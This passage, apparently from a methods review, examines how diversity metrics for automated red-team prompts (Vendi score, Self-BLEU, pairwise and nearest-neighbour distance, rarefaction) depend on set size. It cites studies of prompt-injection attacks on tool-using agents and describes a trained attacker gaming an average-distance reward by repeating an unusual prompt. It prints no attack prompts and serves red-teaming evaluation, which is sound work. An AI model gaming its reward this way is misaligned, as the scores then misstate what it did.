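With a cosine kernel, the score can't exceed the smaller of n and d, because C and K/n have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and there are at most d of them in C and n in K/n. Friedman and Dieng note that no set of images in their experiments could score above 2,048, because the embeddings had 2,048 entries. When d is much smaller than n, the score is faster to calculate from the eigenvalues of C than from those of K/n.

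We can estimate how quickly a very varied source would approach the ceiling by assuming that its embeddings point in uniformly random directions, which is as spread out as they can be. A standard approximation for random matrices then gives a score of about n·e^(−n/2d) when n is below d, and d·e^(−d/2n) when n is above it. The table uses two common embedding lengths.

| Prompts | Ceiling, d = 768 | Random directions, d = 768 | Ceiling, d = 3,072 | Random directions, d = 3,072 |
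|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| 200 | 200 | 176 | 200 | 194 |
| 1,000 | 768 | 523 | 1,000 | 850 |
| 5,000 | 768 | 711 | 3,072 | 2,259 |
| 20,000 | 768 | 753 | 3,072 | 2,845 |

For a source like this, the Vendi score of a set of 50 or 200 prompts would mostly reflect the size of the set. At 1,000 prompts, the score would still be far below its limit, especially with the longer embeddings. Even at 5,000, it would be 7% below the limit with 768-dimensional embeddings and 26% below with 3,072-dimensional ones.

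Red-team prompts are much more alike than random vectors, so their Vendi scores are far lower, but the scores still grow with n. If every pair of prompts had a similarity of exactly 0.8, about the average for Tava's untrained attacker on a single behaviour, the score would be 2.8 for 20 prompts, 4.7 for 200 and 6.6 for 1,000 (the last needs an encoder with at least 1,000 dimensions). In this range the score grows roughly in proportion to n^0.2, even though the similarity between prompts stays the same. The same attacker could therefore score 2.8 with 20 prompts and 4.7 with 200.

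With a cosine kernel, the Vendi score cannot exceed the embedding dimension d, even for an attacker that produces thousands of truly different prompts. The score may therefore level off partly because it is approaching this limit. Real data tend to score far below it; for example, Friedman and Dieng's score for ImageNet, a varied collection of photographs, was 43.9 out of a possible 2,048.

### How quickly the score settles

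Ospanov and Farnia (2025), in *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, tested convergence by calculating scores for increasingly large samples of photographs, faces, videos and text. They stopped at 20,000 items because of the computation required. The exact score took 97 seconds to compute for 10,000 items, 631 seconds for 20,000 and 1,868 seconds for 30,000.

They compared the cosine kernel with the Gaussian kernel, which for embeddings x and y is

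exp(−|x − y|² / (2σ²)),

where |x − y| is the straight-line distance and σ, the bandwidth, is a setting that determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. With embeddings of length 1 and σ = 0.6, a cosine similarity of 0.9 becomes 0.76, a similarity of 0.7 becomes 0.43 and a similarity of 0 becomes 0.06. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to embeddings of infinite length, so only the number of items limits the score.

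On ImageNet, with 768-dimensional embeddings, the cosine-kernel score had almost settled by 5,000 images, but the Gaussian-kernel score (σ = 30) was still climbing steeply at 20,000. The text experiment used 400,000 paragraphs that GPT-4 had written about 100 randomly chosen countries, embedded in 3,072 dimensions. Again the cosine-kernel score settled quickly, while the Gaussian-kernel score (σ = 0.6) was still growing at 20,000 paragraphs. Of the paper's datasets, this one is the most like a set of attack prompts. However, paragraphs about 100 countries presumably fall into fairly clear groups, and prompts that are less clearly grouped might need larger samples.

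Ospanov and Farnia also give figures for images that DALL-E 3 and SDXL generated from a standard set of captions. They do not name the kernel beside these figures, but one of the approximations they report works only with kernels that depend on the difference between two embeddings, such as the Gaussian.

| Images scored | DALL-E 3, order 1 | SDXL, order 1 | DALL-E 3, order 2 | SDXL, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
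| 2,000 | 239.9 | 187.2 | 13.47 | 10.65 |
| 4,000 | 315.4 | 236.5 | 13.51 | 10.70 |
| 6,000 | 357.2 | 264.8 | 13.56 | 10.70 |
| 8,000 | 392.4 | 289.1 | 13.56 | 10.71 |
| 10,000 | not given | 304.4 | not given | 10.72 |

At order 1, DALL-E 3 always scores 28% to 36% higher than SDXL when both have the same number of images. But SDXL with 8,000 images scores 289, well above DALL-E 3 with 2,000, so comparing those two scores would rank the generators in the wrong order.

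The order-2 scores rise by less than 1% over the same range. Much of the order-1 score comes from thousands of tiny eigenvalues, and new images keep adding more of them. Order 2 squares the eigenvalues, which makes the tiny ones negligible, so the score depends almost entirely on the few largest. The order-2 score settles early only when the set is much larger than the score. For example, Attacker A's order-2 score was 6.9 out of 10 at 20 prompts.

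The later paper by Farnia and colleagues shows how easily this can cause confusion. A latent diffusion model that generates faces has a Vendi score of 210.3 in one table and 295.5 in another. Its order-2 score is 10.21 in both. The most likely explanation is that the second calculation used more images, but neither table gives the number of images.

The bandwidth σ also affects convergence. Ospanov and Farnia found that a small σ makes near-copies count as separate items, which raises the score and slows convergence. With σ = 60 on ImageNet, 100 images scored almost the same as 1,000. However, a large enough σ makes every pair of items look alike and pushes every score towards 1. The cosine kernel can also be insensitive to differences in variety. When Ospanov and Farnia made small changes to the variety of a generator's images, the cosine-kernel score hardly moved. A score that converges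 quickly is easier to compare across set sizes, but it may fail to separate attackers that differ.

### What the convergence bounds guarantee

Friedman and Dieng cite a proof by Bach that the error in the entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Ospanov and Farnia note that this result may not guarantee convergence at the sample sizes people use, and they derive their own bounds, which depend on the order and on d.

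At order 1, with a kernel of finite dimension d, the gap between the log score of n items and that of the source is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

√(8d ln(2/δ)/n) · ln(nd/(32 ln(2/δ))).

The formula requires n to be at least 32e² ln(2/δ), or about 870 items for 95% confidence. The gap shrinks as n grows relative to d, and Ospanov and Farnia conclude that a sample size proportional to d is enough. Because of the logarithm, the required n actually grows slightly faster than d, and the constants are very large. With d = 768 and 95% confidence, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1, or about 10% of the score, would take more than a billion items. The evidence that 5,000 images are nearly enough therefore comes from the experiment, and it applies to that encoder and that kind of data.

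For orders 2 and above, the bound does not depend on d, so it also holds for Gaussian kernels. At order 2, it guarantees that 1/√score is within √(32 ln(2/δ)/n) of its true value. This bound is also loose, since a measured score of 13.5 from 20,000 items allows a true score anywhere from about 8 to 26. The scores in the table above are much more stable than the bound guarantees.

Between orders 1 and 2, the required number of items grows in proportion to d^(2−q), where d is the encoder's dimension and q is the order. A researcher who wants to give rare items more weight than order 2 does can choose an order such as 1.5, but the required number of items will then depend somewhat on d.

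### The truncated score

Ospanov and Farnia keep only the t largest eigenvalues so that the score settles as n grows, even with a Gaussian kernel. They divide the sum of the discarded eigenvalues equally among those they keep, so that the total is still 1. For example, if the eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and t is 2, the two that remain become 0.6 and 0.4, and the score drops from 3.22 to 1.96. The truncated score can never exceed t, and Ospanov and Farnia prove that, for any kernel, its error shrinks as n grows relative to t, so t in effect takes the place of the embedding dimension.

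Their main experiments used a cut-off of t = 10,000, and the truncated score settled shortly after 10,000 items. In the DALL-E 3 and SDXL results, the cut-off must have been between 4,000 and 6,000, because truncation changed nothing at 4,000 images but lowered the scores at 6,000. From 8,000 to 10,000 images, SDXL's truncated score rose only from 265.8 to 267.4, while the full score rose from 289.1 to 304.4.

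Truncation does not help with most red-team prompt sets. If a set has fewer than t prompts, the truncated score equals the ordinary one because there are no eigenvalues to discard. A cut-off small enough to matter for 200 prompts would discard much of the variety researchers want to measure. With t = 10, attacker A would keep its true score of 10, but attacker B's would fall from 10.5 to 6.2 because most of its 40 rare types would be discarded. The truncated score therefore measures a different quantity and may rank attackers differently.

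Truncation can also affect published scores, because researchers often use faster approximations for large sets. Ospanov and Farnia prove that two of these, the Nyström method and one based on random Fourier features, estimate the truncated score instead of the full one. On 10,000 SDXL images, the two methods gave 268.3 and 256.2, while the exact score was 304.4. A paper that uses one of them can therefore report a score 12% to 16% lower than a paper that computes the exact score with the same images, encoder and kernel.

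### Dividing by the number of prompts

Dividing the Vendi score by n corrects for its growth with n only when every prompt is completely unlike every other, because the score is then exactly n and the ratio is always 1. For less varied sets, the score normally grows more slowly than n, so the ratio falls as the set gets larger. The division therefore replaces a bias towards large sets with an often stronger bias towards small ones.

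For attacker A, the score divided by n is 0.39 at 20 prompts, 0.18 at 50 and 0.01 at 1,000. A researcher who compared 20 prompts from A with 1,000 from B would find A almost 40 times as varied, although their true order-1 scores are 10 and 10.5. Similarly, DALL-E 3's ratio falls from 0.120 at 2,000 images to 0.049 at 8,000. SDXL's ratio at 2,000 images is 0.094, which is lower than DALL-E 3's at the same size but higher than DALL-E 3's at 8,000. Dividing by n therefore replaces a bias toward larger sets with a bias toward smaller ones.

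Dividing the Vendi score by the number of items, n, doesn't change the ranking of sets of the same size, though it can make the score easier to read. Friedman and Dieng scored sets of five captions for the same image. Captions by five different people averaged 4.88, close to the maximum of 5, while captions from beam search, a standard text-generation method, scored about 3. Since every set had five captions, we can reasonably say that about three-fifths of the beam-search captions were effectively distinct. The same fraction would mean something different for a set of 500 captions, because repetition has many more chances to occur in a large set.

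## Average pairwise distance and Self-BLEU

Unlike the Vendi score, the average cosine distance between pairs of prompts has the same expected value for 20 prompts as for 2,000, if no prompt is compared with itself. But rare attack types barely affect it. Self-BLEU, a score based on shared wording, depends on set size in some papers and not in others because researchers calculate it differently.

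### Distinct pairs and self-pairs

A set of n prompts contains n(n − 1)/2 distinct pairs. If dᵢⱼ is the cosine distance between prompts i and j, the average over distinct pairs is

(2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ dᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) uses this formula to score the variety of a model's outputs.

Let D be the expected distance between two independent prompts from the source. Every distinct pair consists of two such prompts, so its expected distance is D, and the average distance over any number of pairs also has expected value D. Pairs that share a prompt are not independent, but this affects only how much the average varies from one set to the next.

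A common shortcut is to average the whole n-by-n matrix of distances. The matrix includes the n distances between each prompt and itself, which are all 0, so the expected value falls to (1 − 1/n)D. For the three example prompts, the average drops from 0.59 to 0.39. The underestimate is 12.5% with eight prompts, 5% with 20 and 0.5% with 200. Multiplying the average by n/(n − 1) corrects it.

Self-pairs also lower the order-2 Vendi score of small sets, because that score is the reciprocal of the average squared similarity over the whole matrix, including the 1s on the diagonal. If m is the average squared similarity over distinct pairs, the average over the whole matrix is

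1/n + (1 − 1/n)m.

Farnia and colleagues give the order-2 score of the whole source as 1 divided by the expected squared similarity of two independent prompts. This expected squared similarity is also the expected value of m. For attackers A and B, every similarity is 0 or 1, so squaring doesn't change it, and the expected value of m is the chance that two prompts have the same type, which is 0.1 for A and 0.161 for B.

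| Prompts scored | A, average over all entries | A, order-2 score | B, average over all entries | B, order-2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145 | 6.9 | 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.161 = 0.203 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.1 = 0.105 | 9.6 | 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.161 = 0.165 | 6.1 |
| Whole source | 0.1 | 10 | 0.161 | 6.2 |

These are the order-2 Hill numbers given earlier for the two attackers. If n is known, the effect of self-pairs can be removed from a published order-2 score by taking its reciprocal, subtracting 1/n, dividing by 1 − 1/n and taking the reciprocal again. This changes DALL-E 3's order-2 scores from 13.47 to 13.55 at 2,000 images and from 13.56 to 13.58 at 8,000, so self-pairs account for most of the small rise in the published scores.

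The correction is unreliable for very small sets. Five prompts drawn from A all have different types about 30% of the time, which makes m zero and the corrected score infinite. The average distance for such a set is 1, which is too high but still usable.

### The Gini-Simpson index in ASPIRE

When researchers sort prompts into categories, the matching quantity is the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − Σ pᵢ², the chance that two random prompts belong to different categories. The plug-in estimate has the self-pair error, because it allows the same prompt to be drawn twice. He, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *ASPIRE*, report an unbiased version "to account for finite-sample bias":

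1 − Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where nₖ is the number of items in category k and N is the total. ASPIRE is an automated red-teaming system for agents, which are language models that use tools such as email. It looks for cases where an agent obeys instructions hidden in content it retrieves. He and colleagues classify each confirmed vulnerability by the method that hid the instruction and by the harmful consequence. The last column below converts the consequence index to an effective number of categories, 1/(1 − index).

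| Attacker model | Index, methods | Index, consequences | Effective consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 0.674 | 0.736 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 0.665 | 0.709 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.680 | 0.623 | 2.7 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | 0.663 | 0.475 | 1.9 |

All four models use about three effective methods, but Gemini-3.7-Flash produces twice as many effective consequences as Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite. The index makes this gap look smaller because it cannot exceed 1.

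The correction makes little difference here. ASPIRE found up to 96 distinct vulnerabilities, and with N = 96 the uncorrected index for Gemini-3.7-Flash would be 0.728 instead of 0.736. With only ten vulnerabilities, it would be 0.662. He and colleagues also report a normalised entropy, which they do not correct. By the approximation given earlier, this entropy would be only about 0.015 too low with 96 vulnerabilities and six methods.

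The estimator is unbiased only for independent draws, but ASPIRE deliberately searches for consequences it has not yet confirmed. The figures are therefore best read as descriptions of the vulnerabilities found. He et al. give no index for the competing methods, which succeeded in at most 0.7% of attempts, leaving too few cases to analyse.

### What the average misses

The expected average distance is 0.90 for attacker A and 0.84 for attacker B, although B has 44 types and A has 10. Replacing B's 40 rare types with a single type would lower its average only to 0.80, and replacing them with 4,000 types would raise it only from 0.839 to 0.840. A developer therefore cannot tell from the average whether an attacker has dozens of rare types or thousands.

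Average distance can also mislead when types are partly similar. Suppose one attacker has two equally common types with nothing in common, and another has ten equally common types with a similarity of 0.5 between any two. The first has a higher average distance (0.5 versus 0.45) but a lower Vendi score for the whole source (2 versus 5.3). *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) prefers the Vendi score for this reason.

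An attacker can exploit the weakness if its training rewards average distance. Zhao and colleagues compared two rewards for their attacker, one using each new prompt's average similarity to all earlier prompts and the other using only its 16 nearest neighbours. Both gave success rates of about 0.69.

| Diversity measure (higher is more varied) | Reward uses all earlier prompts | Reward uses 16 nearest |
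|---|---|---|
| Average cosine distance | 0.411 | 0.391 |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 0.117 | 0.123 |
| Vendi score, word sequences | 0.896 | 0.964 |
| Self-BLEU, reversed | 0.792 | 0.834 |

Rewarding average distance raised it and lowered the other three measures. Each reward had three training runs, and the differences in average distance and in the embedding-based Vendi score are within the reported spread, so the word-based measures are the stronger evidence. Zhao and colleagues explain that one new prompt hardly changes the average over a long history, so the attacker can keep repeating an unusual prompt and still get the reward.

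An unbiased average can still be imprecise. In sets of 20 independent prompts, attacker B's average distance has a standard deviation of about 0.04, and the true gap between the attackers is 0.06.

### Self-BLEU with one reference or many

BLEU is a score from machine translation that compares a text with one or more reference texts. It finds the share of the text's word sequences, usually of one to four words, that also appear in a reference. It combines the shares for the different lengths and lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) turned BLEU into a diversity score called Self-BLEU, which scores each generated sentence using all the others as references and averages the results. Because a high value means that the sentences repeat each other's wording, many papers report 1 minus Self-BLEU instead.

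When each prompt is scored against all the others, Self-BLEU normally rises with the size of the set, because an extra reference can add matches but cannot remove them. An extra reference can occasionally lower a score through BLEU's brevity penalty. If researchers instead compute BLEU for one pair at a time and average over pairs, the expected value does not change with set size, for the same reason as with average distance.

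Suppose prompts from attackers A and B share all their words if they are the same type and no words otherwise. A prompt's BLEU score, with all other prompts in the set as references, is then 1 if its type appears elsewhere in the set and 0 if not.

| Prompts scored | A, all others as references | B, all others as references | A, averaged over pairs | B, averaged over pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
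| 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

When Self-BLEU is averaged over pairs of prompts, A appears more varied than B at every set size. When each prompt is scored against all the others in its set, A appears more varied only in sets of up to 15 prompts. In larger sets B appears more varied, until the sets are so large that both attackers score nearly 1.

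Published versions differ in this way. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) compares each of 1,000 generated documents with the 4,999 others. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) uses sets of five texts, so each text has four references. *Joint Generator-Ranker Learning for Natural Language Generation* (2022) averages over pairs, counting each pair in both directions because BLEU can change when the text and reference are swapped. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) also averages over pairs, using 20 random samples of model outputs, each the same size as a set of human texts. Matching the sizes isn't needed to keep the expected value of a pairwise average the same, but it does no harm.

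Self-BLEU also depends on the length of the word sequences it compares. One of Zhu and colleagues' models, trained by ordinary maximum likelihood, scores 0.916 with sequences of up to two words and 0.408 with up to five.

Some versions of Self-BLEU have been faulty. *Understanding the Quality-Diversity Trade-off* reports that Zhu and colleagues' code included each sentence among its own references, which guarantees a perfect match. *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation* (2020) defines Self-BLEU as the score of a set against itself, which, taken literally, would give 1 for any set. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (2020) found that the official code keeps the same references after the first evaluation, even though the generated sentences change. Both faults in the code could be present, since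 a sentence would match itself in the first evaluation but not in later ones. Zhu and colleagues' published five-word scores, between 0.408 and 0.780, are too low for every sentence to have been its own reference. Zhu and colleagues also do not make clear how many sentences they scored, as *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries* (2019) points out.

Red-teaming papers also use the name Self-BLEU for different calculations. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a pairwise similarity based on single words, and the later *PersonaTeaming* paper keeps it as the main diversity score to match earlier work. But *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compares each successful prompt with all the others at once. Because attackers find different numbers of successful prompts, Lee and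 colleagues drew 100 random subsets of equal size from each attacker's successes and averaged Self-BLEU over them. According to Lee and colleagues, the usual practice was to score a single subset, which gives the same result on average but with more noise.

The same issue arises when Self-BLEU is part of an attacker's training. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) penalises each new successful prompt for its Self-BLEU against a growing pool of earlier successes and for its average cosine similarity to them. Even if the attacker kept writing the same mixture of prompts, the Self-BLEU penalty would tend to increase as the pool grew, while the cosine penalty would stay the same on average.

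### Nearest-neighbour distance

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from each prompt to the most similar other prompt in the set, averaged over all prompts. It can reveal copies that barely affect the average pairwise distance. If a set consists of 100 completely different prompts, each included twice, its average distance over distinct pairs is 0.995, but its nearest-neighbour distance is 0.

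The nearest-neighbour distance score also shrinks as a set grows, because each new prompt may be closer to an existing prompt than that prompt's previous nearest neighbour was. For attackers A and B, a prompt's nearest neighbour is at distance 0 if its type appears elsewhere in the set and 1 if not, so the expected score is 1 minus the all-references Self-BLEU in the table above. For B, it falls from 0.19 at 20 prompts to 0.07 at 200 and 0.001 at 1,000. A researcher comparing the sets of 20 and 200 would therefore find the smaller one more than twice as varied.

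Real prompts are rarely exact copies, so the decline is more gradual. If a source's embeddings varied smoothly in ten independent directions, ten times as many prompts would shorten the nearest-neighbour distance by about 21% if measured as Euclidean distance, or 37% if measured as cosine distance. With more directions, the decline would be slower.

Nearest neighbours can affect a pairwise average indirectly. Deng and colleagues subtract the embedding of the nearest unsuccessful prompt from that of each successful one, then average the straight-line distances between the resulting vectors. Averaging over distinct pairs avoids self-pair error, but a larger pool of unsuccessful prompts tends to contain closer neighbours, which shortens the vectors. With 2,000 prompts per condition and success rates from 0.08 to 0.28, the pools held roughly 1,440 to 1,840 unsuccessful prompts. In the ten-direction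 example, that difference would change the vectors' length by only about 2%, much less than the variation in the reported scores, which range from 0.87 to 1.11.

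## Rarefaction: comparing sets at an equal number of prompts

Rarefaction is one way to correct for sample size, by scoring every set at the same number of prompts. If one attacker has 200 prompts and another has 20, a researcher can draw 20 prompts at random from the larger set, score them, repeat this many times and average the scores. For type counts, a formula gives the average without random draws.

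### From Sanders to Hill numbers

The marine ecologist Howard Sanders introduced rarefaction in 1968 to compare samples of sea-floor animals that held very different numbers of individuals. He kept each species' observed share fixed and worked out how many species a smaller sample would contain. Suppose a set has ten prompts, and its four attack types appear 5, 3, 1 and 1 times. If the set is reduced to five prompts, each prompt makes up 20% of it. Two types have shares above 20%, so Sanders's method counts both as present. The other two types together make up 20%, which is room for one prompt, so the method adds one more type, for a total of three.

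This is slightly too many. Sanders's method assumes that the common types always appear and that no two prompts from the rare types are alike, and random subsets do not always behave that way. Stuart Hurlbert corrected the method in 1971 by averaging over every possible subset. If a set has n prompts and S types, and type i appears Xᵢ times, the expected number of types among m prompts drawn without replacement is

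S(m) = S − Σ C(n − Xᵢ, m) / C(n, m),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is 0 if b is larger than a. Each fraction is the share of subsets that contain no prompt of type i. In the example there are 252 ways to choose five prompts from ten.

| Type | Prompts | Subsets of five without it | Chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 5 | 1 | 0.996 |
| X | 3 | 21 | 0.917 |
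| Y | 1 | 126 | 0.500 |
| Z | 1 | 126 | 0.500 |
| Expected types | | | 2.91 |

If the prompts are independent draws, this is also an unbiased estimate of the number of types in five new prompts from the same attacker. So rarefying 200 prompts from attacker B to 20 gives 7.8 types on average, the same as drawing 20 new prompts.

Rarefaction was mostly a method for counting species until 2014, when Chao and colleagues extended it to Hill numbers of every order. Their method calculates the average number of types that would appear once, twice, three times and so on in a subset of m prompts, and puts those averages into the Hill formula. In the example, a subset of five prompts has on average 1.52 types that appear once, 0.81 that appear twice, 0.48 three times and 0.10 four or more times. The Hill numbers of orders 0, 1 and 2 are 4, 3.22 and 2.78 for all ten prompts and 2.91, 2.59 and 2.32 for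 a subset of five.

A researcher could instead compute the Hill number of each subset and average the results. This gives the same answer at order 0, but at order 2 the average over all 252 subsets is 2.48 instead of 2.32. Chao and colleagues prefer expected counts, partly because the usual conversions between diversity indices then hold at every size. They find that the two approaches generally give very similar values. The gap here is large because the subsets are tiny. A paper should still say which method it used.

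The worked example uses spiders from an experimental forest in Massachusetts. In one treatment, researchers killed hemlock trees by cutting the bark and left them standing, and in the other they logged the trees.

| Order | Trees left standing, 168 spiders | Logged, 252 spiders | Logged, rarefied to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 37 | 31.7 |
| 1 | 12.1 | 14.4 | 13.8 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 6.8 | 6.7 |

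Nearly half of the 11-species gap disappears at equal size. Fourteen species in the logged plots were singletons, seen only once, and each is missing from a third of all subsets of 168. Together they account for 4.7 of the 5.3 species lost. The order-2 score hardly changes, because singletons add almost nothing to it.

### Rarefying a Vendi score

The Vendi score at order 1 has no such formula, so the researcher has to draw subsets:

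1. Choose a size m no larger than the smallest set.
2. Compute the similarity matrix for the whole set once.
3. Draw m prompts at random without replacement, and keep only their rows and columns of the matrix.
4. Divide by m, find the eigenvalues and compute the score as usual.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few hundred times and average the scores.
6. Do the same for every other set, with the same m, encoder and kernel.

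For the three prompts about pirates and translation, rarefying to two prompts means averaging the scores of the three possible pairs. The average is about 1.7, compared with 1.89 for all three prompts.

Drawing without replacement matters most when m is close to the size of the set. If a researcher draws 200 prompts with replacement from a set of 200, the sample contains only about 127 different prompts on average, and the duplicates lower the score. Drawing more subsets reduces the noise from choosing them at random but adds no information about the attacker. When m equals the size of the set, every subset drawn without replacement is the whole set and the spread between subsets is zero, so this spread is not a confidence interval.

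At order 2 the draws are unnecessary, because a random subset has the same expected squared similarity over distinct pairs as the whole set. If that average is *a*, the self-pair formula given earlier turns it into a rarefied score of

1 / (1/m + (1 − 1/m)a).

### Rarefying a cluster count

Unlike labelled species, clustered prompts can be rarefied in two ways. A researcher can pool the prompts from all attackers, cluster them once, and use the cluster labels as types in Hurlbert's formula, or draw subsets and cluster each one again. The two methods can give very different results because algorithms like DBSCAN identify clusters by the density of the prompts, and a subset is less dense than the full set.

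Suppose attackers A and B share no types, and a researcher has 200 prompts from each. The researcher runs DBSCAN with its usual minimum of five points and rarefies to 20 prompts.

| Method | A at 20 prompts | B at 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster the pool once, drop noise | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Cluster the pool once, count each noise prompt as a type | 8.8 | 7.9 |
| Cluster each subset again | 0.4 | 1.5 |

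With 20 prompts, A's ten types have two prompts each on average, so almost none reaches the minimum of five when DBSCAN runs again on the subset. The labels from the pool remain valid at any subset size, but results based on them depend on the treatment of noise, which in this example contains nearly all of B's rare types. If the minimum is one point, both approaches match the type counts, 8.8 for A and 7.8 for B.

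Clustering again can also raise the count, when a subset leaves out the few prompts that had joined two clusters in the pool.

For comparing attackers, labelling the pool once is usually better, since "type" then has the same meaning at every size. However, the labels depend on who is in the pool. A third attacker whose prompts fall between two of A's clusters could merge them and lower A's count, so researchers should report which prompts they pooled. For matching a published figure, clustering each subset again is the right choice because it shows how many clusters the other team would have found with m of these prompts. To imitate a smaller study, the researcher also has to draw the subset before any other step that compares prompts with each other, such as removing near-duplicates.

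### Prompts that come in groups

Rarefaction by prompt assumes that prompts are independent draws, but attackers often write several prompts for the same target behaviour. Ecologists have the same problem because animals of one species tend to turn up together in a trap or plot. For such data, Chao and colleagues record only whether a species appears in each plot, and rarefy by plot, using the same formula with plots in place of individuals.

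Rarefying by prompt and rarefying by behaviour can give very different results. In a test with 26 behaviours and eight prompts for each, one attack type might account for all eight prompts on a single behaviour and appear nowhere else. That type would be missing from only 0.3% of subsets containing half the prompts, but from 50% of subsets containing half the behaviours. The 50% figure is the relevant one for estimating what a test with 13 behaviours would have found.

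If an attacker learns during a run, a random subset of 1,000 of its prompts mixes early and late ones, whereas an attacker stopped after 1,000 attempts would have produced only early ones. To find out how diverse the prompts from a shorter run would be, a researcher should score the first 1,000 prompts and repeat this over several runs.

### Curves that cross

A rarefied score at one size can show which set is more diverse at that size but mislead about other sizes. The table illustrates this with the expected number of types for attackers A and B as the set grows. The last two columns give the chance that the next prompt belongs to an unseen type, which is the slope of the curve.

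| Prompts | Types, A | Types, B | Next prompt is new, A | Next prompt is new, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 7.8 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 9.9 | 12.9 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 29.3 | 0.00 | 0.07 |

A set of 200 prompts from A has more types than a set of 20 from B, 10.0 to 7.8, although B has almost three times as many types as A when both sets have 200 prompts. Rarefying A's set to 20 prompts lowers its count to 8.8, still above B's 7.8. This correctly shows that A has more types at 20 prompts, but not which has more at 200, and nothing done to A's prompts can make up for the 180 missing from B.

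At 20 prompts A is ahead, but B's curve has a steeper slope because B is adding new types faster, so the ranking may change with more prompts. In an observed set, the slope at the end of the curve is the number of singletons divided by the number of prompts, a ratio also used to estimate sample coverage. But with 20 prompts, A would have about 2.7 singletons on average and B about 3.9, a difference that chance could easily hide or reverse. With 50 prompts each, the difference would be clear.

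The curve's rise from one prompt to two equals the Gini-Simpson index, which is 0.90 for A and 0.84 for B. Hurlbert proposed the expected number of types at each size m as a family of diversity indices, and Chao and colleagues show that this family carries the same information as the Hill numbers of all orders. The full curve therefore shows both how dominant the common types are and how many rare types there are, whereas a count at one size combines the two.

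Curves also let readers choose the size at which they compare sets, so they don't have to agree on one. Someone who plans to collect 50 prompts can read the curves at 50, and a team with 130 prompts can compare its own count of types with the curves at 130. Authors who have type labels can make this possible by publishing the number of prompts of each type, since the formula needs nothing else. For a Vendi score, they can publish the rarefied score at several sizes, along with the embeddings if possible.

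### Equal successes or equal attempts

When only successful prompts are scored, researchers can compare attackers at an equal number of successes or an equal number of attempts. Rarefying every attacker to the same number of successes, as Lee and colleagues did for Self-BLEU, measures the variety of each attacker's successful prompts regardless of how often it succeeds. If each attacker instead gets the same number of attempts and every success is scored, the result reflects both the variety and the number of successful prompts.

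Suppose A succeeds on 25% of its attempts and B on 4%, with the types of their successes distributed as before. After 500 attempts each, A has found 10.0 types in 125 successes and B has found 7.8 in 20. At 50 successes each, B leads by 12.9 types to 9.9, but it needs 1,250 attempts to get there and A needs only 200. The curves cross at 30 successes when plotted against successes, and at about 810 attempts when plotted against attempts.

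A developer with a fixed query budget should compare attackers at equal numbers of attempts, because this predicts how many kinds of weakness the budget will reveal. A researcher who wants to know whether a training method makes an attacker repeat itself should compare at equal numbers of successes, because otherwise a higher success rate can look like greater variety. Papers that propose a new attacker should report both.

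*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) reports measures of each kind. It compares WildTeaming, which draws on 500 clusters of tactics that people had used, with a list of 20 features extracted from a sample of attacks. Each method made 30 attempts at each of 159 harmful requests from a public benchmark. The equal-attempts measure counts unique successes, meaning successful prompts whose similarity to one another is below 0.75. It averages the shares of requests with at least one, two, three, four and five unique successes. With GPT-4o as the target, WildTeaming scored 45.9% and the 20 features scored 49.4%.

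This average equals the mean number of unique successes per request, counting at most five, divided by five. The table converts the scores to that mean and adds the average number of attempts needed for a success. It also gives the average similarity among the first five successes, as an equal-successes measure. The refined list for Llama comes from attacks that had already succeeded against that model.

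| Target | Method | Attempts per success | Unique successes in 30 attempts (up to 5) | Similarity, first five successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | WildTeaming | 6.0 | 3.6 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20 features | 9.2 | 3.0 | 0.705 |
| GPT-4o | WildTeaming | 10.1 | 2.3 | 0.710 |
| GPT-4o | 20 features | 9.2 | 2.5 | 0.709 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | WildTeaming | 11.7 | 0.9 | 0.740 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 features | 12.0 | 1.0 | 0.724 |
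| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 refined features | 9.5 | 1.2 | 0.740 |

On Gemini and GPT-4o, the method that needed fewer attempts per success found more unique attacks, while the similarity of the first five successes was nearly equal. The refined list for Llama also found more unique attacks than WildTeaming at the same similarity, so its advantage probably comes from yield. Only the ordinary 20-feature list on Llama found more unique attacks without needing fewer attempts per success, and its first successes were slightly less alike. Bravansky and colleagues offer another explanation for the Gemini result. They kept only features that appeared in at least 5% of the sampled attacks, and Gemini responds well to rarer ones. Both explanations may be true.

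### Two uses on language-model text in 2026

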